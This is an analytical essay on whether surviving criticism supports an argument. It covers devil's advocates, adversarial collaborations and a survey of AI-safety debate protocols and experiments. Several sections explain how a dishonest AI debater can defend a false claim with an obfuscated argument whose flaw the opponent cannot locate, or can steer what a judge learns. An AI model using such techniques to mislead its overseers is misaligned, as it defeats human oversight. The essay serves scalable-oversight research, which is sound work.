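Groups should therefore be good at settling objections to an argument's logic. One person who notices that a word has changed its meaning, or who has a counterexample like van Inwagen's story of Alice, can usually convince everyone else. But someone has to find the flaw first, and no reader could have convinced others of the contradiction in Gödel's axioms before Leo-II found it. The others also have to be able to follow the explanation, so an objection in modal logic may be demonstrable among logicians but not in most philosophy departments. A judge in an AI debate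 can also have trouble following an explanation.

Objections about what a text says or what scientists have found probably fall in the middle. A lone specialist who says everyone has misread Kant may need a second specialist to agree before the others believe it.

Groups should be worst at settling objections that depend on how plausible a premise seems, such as the premise that God could have a good reason to allow horrendous evil. Philosophers don't share a system for judging this, so the outcome is likely to depend on who takes part, and a group of like-minded people may become more confident without learning much. Trouche and colleagues discuss a similar case involving probability problems that experts had long disputed. Ordinary people found arguments for the standard answer to these problems no more persuasive than arguments against it.

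Comparing groups with different leanings is one way to tell which kind of objection is at issue. If atheists and theists both conclude that an objection succeeds, someone has probably demonstrated that it does, though both groups could share a mistake. If each group's verdict matches what most of its members already believed, the discussion has provided little evidence about whether the objection succeeds.

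The difference greatly affects how much surviving criticism should raise our confidence in an argument. In the earlier example, surviving five critics raised confidence from 30 to 57 percent, but only because one critic who saw the flaw could convince everyone else. If it takes two such critics to convince the rest, confidence rises to 37 percent, and if it takes three, to only 31 percent. After decades of criticism, we can therefore be quite sure that a short, famous argument is valid, but we may have learned very little about whether its disputed premises are true.

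## Do devil's advocates and adversarial collaborations make criticism a better test?

A group that worries about agreeing too easily can give someone the job of objecting. The Catholic Church did this for almost 400 years, starting in 1587. An official called the promoter of the faith argued against declaring candidates saints, looking for faults in their character and natural explanations for their supposed miracles. A "God's advocate" argued the other side, so people came to call the promoter the devil's advocate (Varol, 2018).

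In 1983 Pope John Paul II changed the canonisation procedure, and the promoter of the faith, known as the devil's advocate, stopped acting as an opponent. John Paul II went on to canonise 482 people, compared with 98 by all the earlier popes of the twentieth century. The old devil's advocates may have been preventing mistakes, or they may have been keeping out people who deserved to be saints. We can't tell which from these numbers, because nobody can check who is really a saint, and the new rules also required fewer miracles.

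### Does a devil's advocate help?

Many organisations now appoint devil's advocates. In a 1986 experiment, the management researchers David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared this with two other ways for groups to tackle a business problem. With devil's advocacy, half the group proposed a plan and the other half criticised it. With dialectical inquiry, the other half had to produce a rival plan based on opposite assumptions. The remaining groups talked until they reached a consensus. Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry both led to better recommendations than consensus, and dialectical inquiry was best at bringing out good assumptions. But the consensus groups were happier with their decisions and keener to keep working together.

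Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, suggest that structured conflict makes better use of group members' abilities. Groups that used it made better recommendations than their members did on average, but consensus groups did not. In 1990 Charles Schwenk combined the results of earlier experiments and found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than relying on expert advice that nobody had criticised. It is less clear whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry is better. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, studied 25 groups and found that devil's advocacy took longer but produced better assumptions, the opposite of the 1986 result.

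This is fairly good evidence that some organised criticism is better than none. But the tasks had no agreed right answers, so the researchers measured how good the plans seemed rather than how often critics found a flaw.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that pretending to disagree works as well as real disagreement. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which each participant read arguments about a compensation case. The researchers had written the arguments but presented them as coming from other participants. Two of these supposed participants agreed with the real one that the compensation should be low. In some versions, another argued for high compensation, either as his true opinion or because the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. His arguments were identical in both cases, so any difference in people's reactions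 had to come from whether they thought he meant them.

Nemeth's group found that a devil's advocate mainly prompted people to think of more support for the view they already held. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then found that a real dissenter stimulated more and better solutions than any of three kinds of devil's advocate. One kind privately agreed with the position he had to argue for, one disagreed with it, and nobody knew what the third believed.

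*Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, an interview in Behavioral Scientist, suggests that devil's advocates do worse than real dissenters because real disagreement stimulates other people's thinking, and because you can't properly argue with someone who is pretending. A real dissenter can answer back and might change their mind. But this doesn't fully explain why the devil's advocates who believed what they were saying also did worse. Perhaps people take an objection less seriously once they know somebody asked for it.

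Varol's conclusion that appointing a devil's advocate "doesn't work" goes too far. Nemeth's experiments mainly show that assigned dissent is worse than real dissent, and the earlier ones suggest that it is better than seeking consensus. The weakness of assigned dissent also probably matters less when a flaw is easy to demonstrate. A counterexample like van Inwagen's story of Alice refutes an inference even if the person who thought of it was assigned to object.

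Real dissenters may also notice flaws that an appointed devil's advocate would miss, since a group that appoints one of its own members may get someone who shares its blind spots. In the earlier example, adding critics with the same blind spots hardly raised confidence in an argument, while adding outsiders raised it a lot.

### Agreeing on a test in advance

In an adversarial collaboration, people who really disagree design a test together. They say beforehand what each side expects and how they will interpret the possible results, often with help from a neutral researcher. They aim for a more severe test, one that a mistaken theory would probably fail.

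An early example of adversarial collaboration is a 2001 paper by Barbara Mellers, Ralph Hertwig and Daniel Kahneman. Kahneman and Amos Tversky had found that people who read a description of a woman who sounds like a feminist often say she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This can't be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Hertwig thought the mistake would disappear if researchers asked how many out of 100 such women were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers. He also thought that some people took "bank tellers and feminists" to mean everyone in either group. He and Kahneman agreed on wordings to test, with Mellers as arbiter. People still made the mistake in some conditions, and the two men published separate interpretations of the results.

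### Testing two theories of consciousness

The most ambitious example so far compares two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience. According to global workspace theory, we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, in a sudden burst of activity called ignition. On this theory, the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is especially important for this process. According to integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself, and the network responsible is probably towards the back of the brain.

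*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the Cogitate Consortium's test of the two theories. Proponents of each theory helped design the test and agreed in advance on what would count as passing or failing. Neutral researchers collected and analysed the data.

The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, which stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They had to spot particular targets, such as one face and one object, and could ignore some of the other images completely. This helped separate seeing an image from responding to it. The researchers scanned 120 people with functional MRI, which tracks blood flow, and 102 with magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who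 had electrodes inside their skulls.

| Question | Workspace theory's prediction | Integrated information theory's prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is there information about what the person sees? | The prefrontal cortex has information about the type of image and which way it faces | The back of the brain has the most, and the prefrontal cortex adds nothing | Both areas had information about the type, but only the back clearly had it about direction; the prefrontal cortex added nothing |
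| How long does the activity last? | Prefrontal bursts occur when the image appears and when it disappears | Activity at the back lasts as long as the image | Prefrontal bursts occurred only when the image appeared; some activity at the back lasted |
| Which areas work together? | The prefrontal cortex briefly synchronises with areas that respond to faces or objects | Areas at the back stay synchronised | The agreed measure supported neither; another measure found only brief connections, including some with the prefrontal cortex |

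The missing burst was the most serious problem for workspace theory. Of the 655 electrodes in the prefrontal areas, 123 responded when an image appeared, but the main analysis found none that also responded when it disappeared. The same analysis found electrodes in visual areas that responded at both times, so the method could detect them. The most serious problem for integrated information theory was the lack of lasting synchronisation.

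Neither camp gave up its theory. Supporters of integrated information theory said that the results fitted their overall claim, and that the experiment might have missed the synchronisation because it had too few electrodes in the early visual areas (12, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex). They also said that they might have predicted the wrong frequency.

Stanislas Dehaene, who developed workspace theory with colleagues, responded in a 2026 lecture, *La “distillation” des corrélats neuronaux de la perception consciente*. He accepts that the theory's prediction about images disappearing failed, but says it was not central. He thinks participants probably became conscious of each image only briefly and then thought about something else, so they didn't consciously notice it disappear.

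Dehaene can defend this reply by citing the protocol, Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues' *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (2023), which states that a burst should follow the disappearance "if this offset is consciously detected". The collaborators had used a surprise memory test to check that people were conscious of the images, but the test doesn't show how long they were conscious of them.

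Dehaene and others, including Lucia Melloni of the consortium, have since tested his explanation. If becoming conscious of something briefly occupies the workspace, it should delay people's responses to a sound. An image's appearance delayed responses considerably, even when the image was irrelevant, but its disappearance had very little effect. So the explanation had a new consequence that turned out to be true, which makes it better than a mere exception. But the result persuades only people who accept that the delay measures consciousness, which workspace theory itself implies.

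Zimmer (2025) reports in the New York Times that 124 experts signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience and saying that the experiment didn't test the theory's fundamental claims. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that they tested each theory's claims about the brain, and that a theorist could revise those claims while keeping the mathematical or computational core. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which is about another adversarial collaboration, warns that looking for a test on which every theory makes a prediction can lead researchers to test peripheral claims.

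The experiment therefore refuted neither theory, but it made their survival more informative. Without the agreement, supporters of workspace theory could have reported the bursts that occurred as a success and never mentioned the ones that didn't. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2026), by Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, describes a further collaboration that will test the two theories in other primates and in mice.

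### Do the participants change their minds?

Adversarial collaboration can also help people find out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a 2023 Forecasting Research Institute project that brought together 11 people who were very worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a permanent collapse) by 2100 and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

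The sceptics' median estimate of the risk rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Even this small change was not all due to argument. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had been paying more attention to the risk since the release of GPT-4. The project followed up on a 2022 tournament in which experts and superforecasters had also failed to persuade each other.

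The participants looked for "cruxes", which are questions, usually to be answered by 2030, that would change their estimates. In one of the report's illustrations, someone who estimates the risk at 25 percent thinks there is a 20 percent chance of an event that would lower that estimate to 6.2 percent. To be consistent, this person has to raise the estimate to 29.7 percent if the event doesn't happen. Stating a crux in advance therefore stops people from treating every outcome as support for their view.

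One of the best cruxes was whether evaluators would find by 2030 that an AI system could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. But the researchers calculated that learning the answer would on average close only about 5 percent of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the rest of the disagreement. The worried group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics expected the world to change slowly. The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer, with medians of 40 and 30 percent for a wider range of very bad outcomes.

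Participants in other adversarial collaborations report more change in beliefs. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 researchers from 13 projects. About a third said that beliefs had changed, about a quarter said that they hadn't, and most of the rest gave more complicated answers. These figures may overstate how often beliefs change, since nobody who had abandoned a collaboration took part. The neuroscientist Anil Seth told Zimmer that the most we can hope for is that *other* people change their minds. This is close to van Inwagen's idea that a debater should try to convince the agnostics, not the opponent.

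### What could philosophers agree on in advance?

Some philosophical disputes are partly testable. For example, a defender and a critic of the view that knowledge is justified true belief could predict how people in several countries would judge new cases like Gettier's story of Smith. They would also have to agree on how much those judgments matter, because even if most people say that Smith doesn't know, they could be wrong.

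No experiment is likely to show whether God could have a good reason to allow horrendous evil. But an atheist and a theist could write down the exact premises and define the main terms, so that neither could change them later unnoticed. They could say how likely they think each premise is, which would show where they disagree. They could also choose judges with different views and agree to count an objection as successful only if both the theists and the atheists among them accepted it.

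Collaborators would face a more demanding test if they said in advance which consequences they would refuse to accept. Suppose the theist thinks that God allows terrible crimes because free will is so valuable, but says she would give up this defence if it implied that people shouldn't prevent crimes either. The atheist can then try to prove that it does. If he succeeds, she can still accept the implication and keep her defence, but everyone will see that she has changed her standard. If she can't name any consequence that would change her mind, the fact that she still holds her position is no evidence for it.

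Such commitments could make survival considerably more informative. In the earlier example, confidence in a surviving argument fell from 80 to 55 percent when the defender could explain away half of all real flaws. If prior commitments limited the defender to explaining away a fifth of them, confidence would be 71 percent.

The commitments might also be mistaken. The theist may discover that the consequence she ruled out follows from something she has much better reason to believe, in which case she ought to change her standard. Two philosophers could also choose a question because it is easy to state precisely, even though it has little bearing on their dispute. When philosophers disagree about what counts as a good reason, as the two groups in the AI project partly did, agreeing on a fair test may be as hard as settling the original question.

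## Is refuting a falsehood easier than defending it?

Working in Germany from the 1950s on, the logicians Paul Lorenzen and Kuno Lorenz developed a kind of debate in which the rules alone determine which claims a perfect debater can defend. A proponent asserts a statement and an opponent attacks it. Anyone who asserts "A and B" must defend whichever half the other player picks, while anyone who asserts "A or B" may choose which half to defend. A player attacks "if A then B" by asserting A, and the other player must then defend B or attack A. The proponent may assert a simple statement, such as "it is raining", only if the opponent has already asserted it, so the outcome doesn't depend on whether it is actually raining.

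Suppose the proponent says, "If it is raining and cold, then it is raining." The opponent has to attack by asserting that it is raining and cold. The proponent asks for the first half, the opponent has to say that it is raining, and the proponent repeats this and wins. If the proponent had said, "If it is raining or cold, then it is raining," the opponent could have defended "raining or cold" by choosing "cold", and the proponent would have lost.

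A formula is valid, meaning true whichever of its simple statements are true, exactly when the proponent can beat every possible opponent. Winning a single game proves little, because the opponent may have played badly. What the proponent can defend also depends on the rules. Under Lorenzen's original rules, the proponent can't defend "either it is raining or it isn't", which is valid in ordinary logic, but can if the rules let players go back and change an earlier answer.

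### AI debate

Some AI safety researchers hope that debates between AI systems can favour the truth on ordinary questions too, even when the judge knows much less than the debaters. Developers often train AI systems by having people rate their answers, but this stops working when people can't tell which answers are good. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person then decides which system said the most useful true things. Only one system can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

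In their example, two debaters, Alice and Bob, are asked where the judge should go on holiday. Alice answers "Alaska" and Bob answers "Bali". Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when neither side expects another statement to change the judge's mind. The judge hears only the line of argument that both debaters thought mattered most, not every argument about Alaska and Bali. If Alice switches to Hawaii, she loses because she has abandoned her first answer.

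The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true of a debate, a system trained to win should learn to be honest, because the other side would expose its lies. Irving and colleagues say that whether the claim is true in a particular setting is an empirical question. It was false for the brothers in Plato's *Euthydemus*, who could refute true and false statements equally well.

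### Driving a liar to a single number

Their main theoretical argument for debate comes from complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory computers need to solve problems. They replace the human judge with a fast checking program. If only Alice speaks, the program can confirm answers that have a short proof, such as the solution to a sudoku. If Bob can reply, Alice needs a statement that convinces the program whatever he says. With more turns, she needs a first statement that lets her answer any reply Bob makes, then any reply to that answer, and so on, so that the program sides with her at the end.

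If the number of turns can grow as a fixed power of the question's length, perfect play gives the right answer to every problem in PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve, given unlimited time, with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's length. They include many problems whose answers nobody knows how to check quickly without an opponent.

Suppose, for example, that Alice says there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She then has to say how many are in each half of that range. Her two figures must add up to seven, so at least one is wrong.

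1. Alice says there are four from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob disputes the second figure, which should be two.
2. Alice says there is one from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16. Bob again disputes the second figure, which should be one.
3. Alice says there is one from 13 to 14 and one from 15 to 16. Bob disputes the second figure, which should be zero.
4. Alice says that 15 is prime and 16 isn't. The judge works out that 15 is 3 × 5, and Alice loses.

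Bob could have traced the extra prime wherever Alice had put it. If she had told the truth, all her figures would have been right and he would have had nothing to dispute. The judge only has to add figures and test one number. The dispute takes just 100 rounds for the numbers up to 2^100, which is about 10^30.

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) show that the judge has to read very little. If Alice's calculation has about a million (2^20) simple steps, she can write down the result of each one, and Bob can name one that he says is wrong. The judge reads 20 bits to learn which step Bob means and three more to check it. They prove that, for any problem this kind of debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits the judge needs to read grows only with the logarithm of the problem's length.

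These results assume that the debaters can do any calculation, however long. Bob can choose the right half only if he knows how many primes it contains. For numbers up to 2^100, the fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2^50 steps. For numbers up to 2^200, it takes roughly 2^100 steps, more than any real AI system could do. Irving and colleagues therefore call the comparison with complexity theory only an analogy.

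### Knowing that there is a flaw but not where

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe a related problem in human debates they organised at OpenAI in late 2019. The debates were about physics puzzles, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The dishonest debaters often dodged questions or used ambiguous words, then claimed to have meant whatever suited them best.

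The researchers' remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater can question a copy of the opponent from the moment the opponent made a statement. The copy doesn't know what has happened since. AI systems can be copied this way, and in human debates a teammate can stand in for the copy. Cross-examination makes monster-barring harder, because a debater who redefines a term is likely to contradict the copy.

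Cross-examination didn't help when a dishonest debater gave a long argument with a mistake that the honest debater couldn't find. In 2020 Barnes named this the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose Alice says that a 600-digit number is prime, although it is the product of two large primes. Bob can use a quick test to show that the number has factors without finding them. Alice divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into ten ranges and says that none contains a factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false, but to know which, Bob would have to find the factor, and nobody knows a practical way to do that with an ordinary computer. If he guesses, he has a 1 in 10 chance of choosing the right range. If Alice then divides each range he chooses into ten more, his chance of choosing correctly six times in a row is one in a million.

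To build such an argument for a false claim F, Alice picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false. She then argues that A is true and that if A is true, so is F. The first part of her argument is wrong if A is false, and the second is wrong if A is true, because F is false. Bob knows that one part is wrong, but he can't tell which unless he knows whether A is true. Alice doesn't need to know which part is wrong either. She can break each part down in a similar way, and after ten rounds her argument consists of 1,024 claims, exactly one of which is false.

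The judge can't believe Bob merely because he says there must be a mistake somewhere, since a dishonest Bob could say the same about a sound argument. Lewis made the same kind of reply to Unger's argument against swizzlesticks, and it works only for people who are already as certain as Lewis was that swizzlesticks exist. So with an obfuscated argument, a lie can be easy to tell but nearly impossible to refute, even if both debaters are equally able and know that the claim is false.

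### Writing out the whole argument

One repair is to make Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check one at a time. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, design debates in which Bob reads the argument and points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. An honest Bob can go through the steps in order until he finds the mistake, which takes little more effort than solving the problem himself. He wins even if Alice has unlimited computing power. When human judgments are predictable, the judge needs the same number of them however long the argument is.

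They also allow for variation in people's judgments. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and she leaves one out because she thinks its methods are flawed. She has to estimate what percentage of people would agree, say 75 percent. If Bob objects, the judge asks a sample of people, and Alice wins if the result is close enough to her estimate. This works well only if small errors in such estimates can't add up to a large error in the conclusion.

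The disadvantage of the new rules is that Alice can defend only conclusions for which she can write a complete argument that people could check if they had enough time. The debate about primes, by contrast, was impressive because nobody had to list 10^30 numbers.

### Putting probabilities on the steps

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) return to breaking a claim into sub-claims without writing everything out. Alice supplies the sub-claims, and Bob now estimates how likely each one is to be true instead of looking for the false one. Alice then picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. If she is right, her reward increases with the size of his error. The debate continues with that sub-claim, and a person settles the last question.

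Suppose Alice has broken a false claim into ten parts, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each part a 90 percent chance of being true, but says that they are not all true. Alice will probably pick a true part, and Bob's figure for it will be only ten percentage points off. If she breaks that part down in the same way, he will be off by at most about one percentage point, so she gains very little by hiding a flaw that she can't find herself.

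These rules can also defeat sound arguments. If a true claim depends on all ten parts of its argument being true, a dishonest Bob can reject the claim by doubting each part slightly, and Alice can show only that he was slightly wrong about each one. An obfuscated argument would look much the same to the judge. The protocol's guarantee that an honest Alice can win therefore holds only if her argument is stable, meaning that its conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in the probabilities of its parts.

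The first version of the main proof mistakenly defined stability using conditional probabilities (how likely one sub-claim is given others) instead of the probability of each sub-claim on its own. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the mistake, and the corrected version, dated July 2026, lists them as authors.

The corrected result covers honest performance only on average over many questions, so Alice might still get away with a lie on a particular one. It also shows only that for each strategy Alice settles on, Bob has a good response, which may depend on that strategy in complicated ways. The bound on his effort grows more than eightfold with each extra sub-claim she can use at a step, so the method is practical only if she uses few.

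### Checking at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler protocol for the same kind of argument. Alice breaks her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Bob then either shows that her argument is too sensitive to mistakes, in which case she loses, or picks a sub-claim at random for her to break down next. After an agreed number of rounds, a person judges the last sub-claim.

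Suppose everyone agrees that a statistical assumption is justified if most of the 99 published papers on it are correct and support it. Alice lists 66 that she says do. If the assumption isn't justified, at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Bob doesn't need to know which ones, because if he checks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance of catching an error, which is slightly more than 1 in 4.

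If Alice says that 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, a single bad paper among her 50 could change the result. A random check might have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it, and Bob might have to check all 50 to be sure. The rules instead let him reject her argument as too sensitive. Li and colleagues argue that people should be suspicious of a conclusion that depends on many uncertain judgments and would change if one of those judgments changed.

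Fractional block sensitivity measures how hard it is for Bob to find a false sub-claim. He chooses how often to check each sub-claim so that, if the main claim is false, he has the best guaranteed chance of picking a false one. The sensitivity is 1 divided by that chance, so a chance of 1 in 4 gives a sensitivity of 4. For Alice's claim about 50 papers, it is 50. If an argument needs all its premises, its sensitivity equals the number of premises, because there may be only one false premise to find.

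Suppose the debate has three levels, each with a sensitivity of at most 4. If Alice's original claim is false, Bob has at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking a false sub-claim at each level, so his chance of catching her in a single run is at least 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4, or 1 in 64. After 191 runs, he has at least a 95 percent chance of having caught her. The bottom level of the full tree could have 99^3, or 970,299, sub-claims. If the sensitivity were 50 at each level, Bob could need about 374,000 runs to reach the same confidence.

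In this debate, survival can be strong evidence. Suppose a claim starts with a 30 percent chance of being true, and an honest Alice can always defend it if it is true. Surviving 191 runs raises that chance to at least about 90 percent. Unlike the earlier example of ten critics, this calculation doesn't require a guess about how good the critics are, because the rules guarantee a minimum detection rate.

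The new protocol also improves on the one that uses probabilities. Its guarantee holds for every question, not just on average, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does.

### Can a better protocol avoid the cost?

Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better for this kind of argument if it can learn about human judgments only by asking for them. Suppose every step has a sensitivity of at least *ρ*, there are *d* levels, and the questions at the bottom are all different. A judge who wants an error rate of at most *ε* then needs at least (1 − 2*ε*)*ρ^d* human judgments, including any that Bob requests. This holds even if Bob is honest and the judge can see the whole tree of sub-claims. With a sensitivity of 4, three levels and an error rate of 5 percent, the minimum is 58 judgments. The protocol uses 191, one per run, which is about 3.3 times that minimum.

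The saving disappears if an argument needs all its parts. In the recipe for defending a false claim F, each claim has two parts and both have to be true, so the sensitivity is 2. After ten rounds, a random path has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the false claim. Being 95 percent sure of finding it would take about 3,000 runs, which is slower than checking all 1,024 claims. The protocol helps when the evidence is redundant enough that a false conclusion needs many flaws, but its method for finding hidden flaws is no better than those of earlier protocols.

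Bob may not be necessary. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that one debater may be more able than the other and that both may be untruthful. They design methods in which a single AI system has to prove its answer to a judge who checks parts of its work. One method works if changing a small fraction of the human judgments would not change the answer, so it also relies on redundancy. They cite a proof that no such method can work for every calculation that relies on outside judgments. If the answer depends on every one of many judgments, the judge may have to check them all.

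A falsehood is easier to refute than to defend if the critic can find the flaw in the argument for it, or if that argument must contain so many flaws that a random check will soon find one. If the argument needs only one well-hidden flaw, the falsehood may be easier to defend.

### What the guarantee needs

The protocol with random checks protects the truth only if all of the following hold:

- Every claim in the debate has a definite yes-or-no answer.
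- Everyone agrees beforehand on a simple rule for working out the answer to a claim from the answers to its sub-claims. The rule gives the right answer whenever those answers are right, and people can easily tell whether Alice's sub-claims fit it.
- If the original claim is true, Alice can find sub-claims that stay within the sensitivity limit at every level, and can answer all of them correctly.
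- Within the agreed number of levels, the debate reaches questions that a person can settle with a single judgment.
- Those judgments are right.
- Bob can calculate the sensitivity and choose sub-claims at random with the right probabilities, and there is time for enough runs.

The effect depends on which assumption fails. If Alice can't find a robust argument for a true claim, she loses and the judge accepts a false refutation. Surviving this debate is therefore much stronger evidence for a claim than losing it is against one. If people misjudge the final questions or have agreed on a bad rule, a false claim can survive every run. Repeating the debate won't expose a mistake that all the judges share.

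Irving and colleagues already worried that judges tend to accept arguments for what they believe, and that Bob might need premises that both debaters know to be true but the judge doesn't accept. They suggest using several judges, training them, or identifying the questions that people judge badly.

A judge can reach the correct verdict and still learn things the debate wasn't supposed to teach. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater can usually win with many different sets of true statements, and can choose among them to influence what the judge learns about some other question. In their model of a debate with cross-examination, each round can reveal only a little about that question, but the information can still add up steadily over many rounds.

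The theorems also describe what good debaters can do, but developers have to train systems to debate that well. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study systems that don't know in advance how the judge decides and have to learn it from the verdicts. They describe problems that competing debaters can't learn to solve, but that cooperating debaters can learn to solve after a fixed number of mistakes. They also show that a few wrong verdicts can cause many more wrong answers, because the debaters see only who won, never the right answers. Alice may therefore lose while defending a true claim because she never learned the defence that would beat every opponent.

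## Does the true side win in experiments with AI debate?

Researchers can test AI debate on questions with an accepted correct answer, and measure both how often the true side wins and how much debate improves the judge's accuracy. People often confuse these two measures. If a judge is right 85 percent of the time alone and 79 percent of the time after hearing debates, the true side wins nearly four debates in five, but the debates make the judge less accurate. If another judge goes from 41 to 58 percent, the debates help a lot, although the false side still wins 42 percent of them.

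Most early experiments imitated a judge who knows much less than the debaters by asking questions about a story that only the debaters could read. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and others found that debates of one or two turns didn't make judges significantly more accurate. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had more success with longer debates between people, mostly from a university debate team. Judges were right 84 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent in consultancy, where a single adviser argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, judges were right 78 percent of the time with debate and 80 percent with consultancy. In 2024 Akbir Khan and others found that debates between AI systems could help too, and that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. But Elasky, Nakasako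 and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the story, so some of that advantage probably came from debaters quoting the relevant passages. In another 2024 study, led by Zachary Kenton, some tasks hid nothing from the judge, and on those tasks debate didn't consistently beat asking the judge directly.

### People judging unfamiliar topics

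Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people in total. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten technical topics such as nuclear fusion and quantum computers. Most people know little about these subjects, so they didn't hide a text.

Participants first said what they believed about the general topic, for example whether anyone has built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. They then chose between two specific statements. In this example, the statements were that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, constraining an existing market, and that it paid for exploratory research and then decided such flights weren't viable. After reading a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, they chose again.

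In the main experiment, 92 people did this, and the number who were right rose from 38 to 53 (41.3 to 57.6 percent). Nineteen people switched to the true statement and four switched away from it. Another 80 people questioned a single consultant instead, and the number who were right went from 41 to 39 (51.3 to 48.8 percent). Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 on a scale of 100, compared with a rise from 58 to 68 after debate.

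The people who read debates started below 50 percent, so about half of their gain brought them back to the level of guessing. Their final score, 53 right out of 92, isn't clearly better than guessing either. But in two of the other experiments, 232 people read the same kind of debate before discussing it with others. Among all 324 people, the share who were right rose from 48 to 59 percent, which is very unlikely to be luck. It is less certain that debate beats consultancy, because the final scores, 57.6 percent for debate and 48.8 percent for consultancy, are close enough that the difference could be chance.

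Prior beliefs mattered a great deal. In the main experiment, people whose general belief was true went from 62 to 70 percent right, and people whose general belief was false went from 20 to 44 percent. The second group gained more, but the false side still won most of the debates they judged. (Neither group's change is statistically significant on its own.)

Discussing the debate afterwards didn't help. In the experiment with human discussion groups, 63 percent of people were right before the discussion and 62 percent after, though they became more confident. Discussion helped a lot in the earlier experiments on logic puzzles, but there one person could show the others why an answer was right, which someone who remembers reading about Concorde can't do. Combining people's separate verdicts worked better. When the researchers sorted participants into groups of three and took a majority vote,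 the majority was right in 43 percent of groups before the debates and 62.5 percent after.

### AI models as judges

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to AI models weaker than the debaters. The table shows how often each model chose the true statement.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 percent | 96.0 percent |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 percent | 91.3 percent |
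| GPT-4o | 86.4 percent | 84.9 percent |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 percent | 79.0 percent |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 percent | 90.4 percent |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4 percent | 62.8 percent |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 percent | 47.5 percent |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2 percent | 58.6 percent |

Only GPT-5.2's rise and Gemma's fall are statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4's fall is not quite significant (p = .068). Claude also did about as badly with a consultant, dropping from 84.4 to 76.6 percent.

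The true side won more often with these models as judges than with human judges, except with Gemma, mainly because the models had already learned many of the facts. Suppose that a claim has a 30 percent chance of being true, and that a judge is equally accurate about true and false claims. If Claude Sonnet 4 judges the claim true, our confidence in it should rise to 71 percent without a debate, but only to 62 percent after one. For GPT-5.2, it should rise to 71 percent without a debate and 80 percent after one. So winning a debate judged by either model is evidence for a claim, but Claude's verdict is stronger evidence without the debate.

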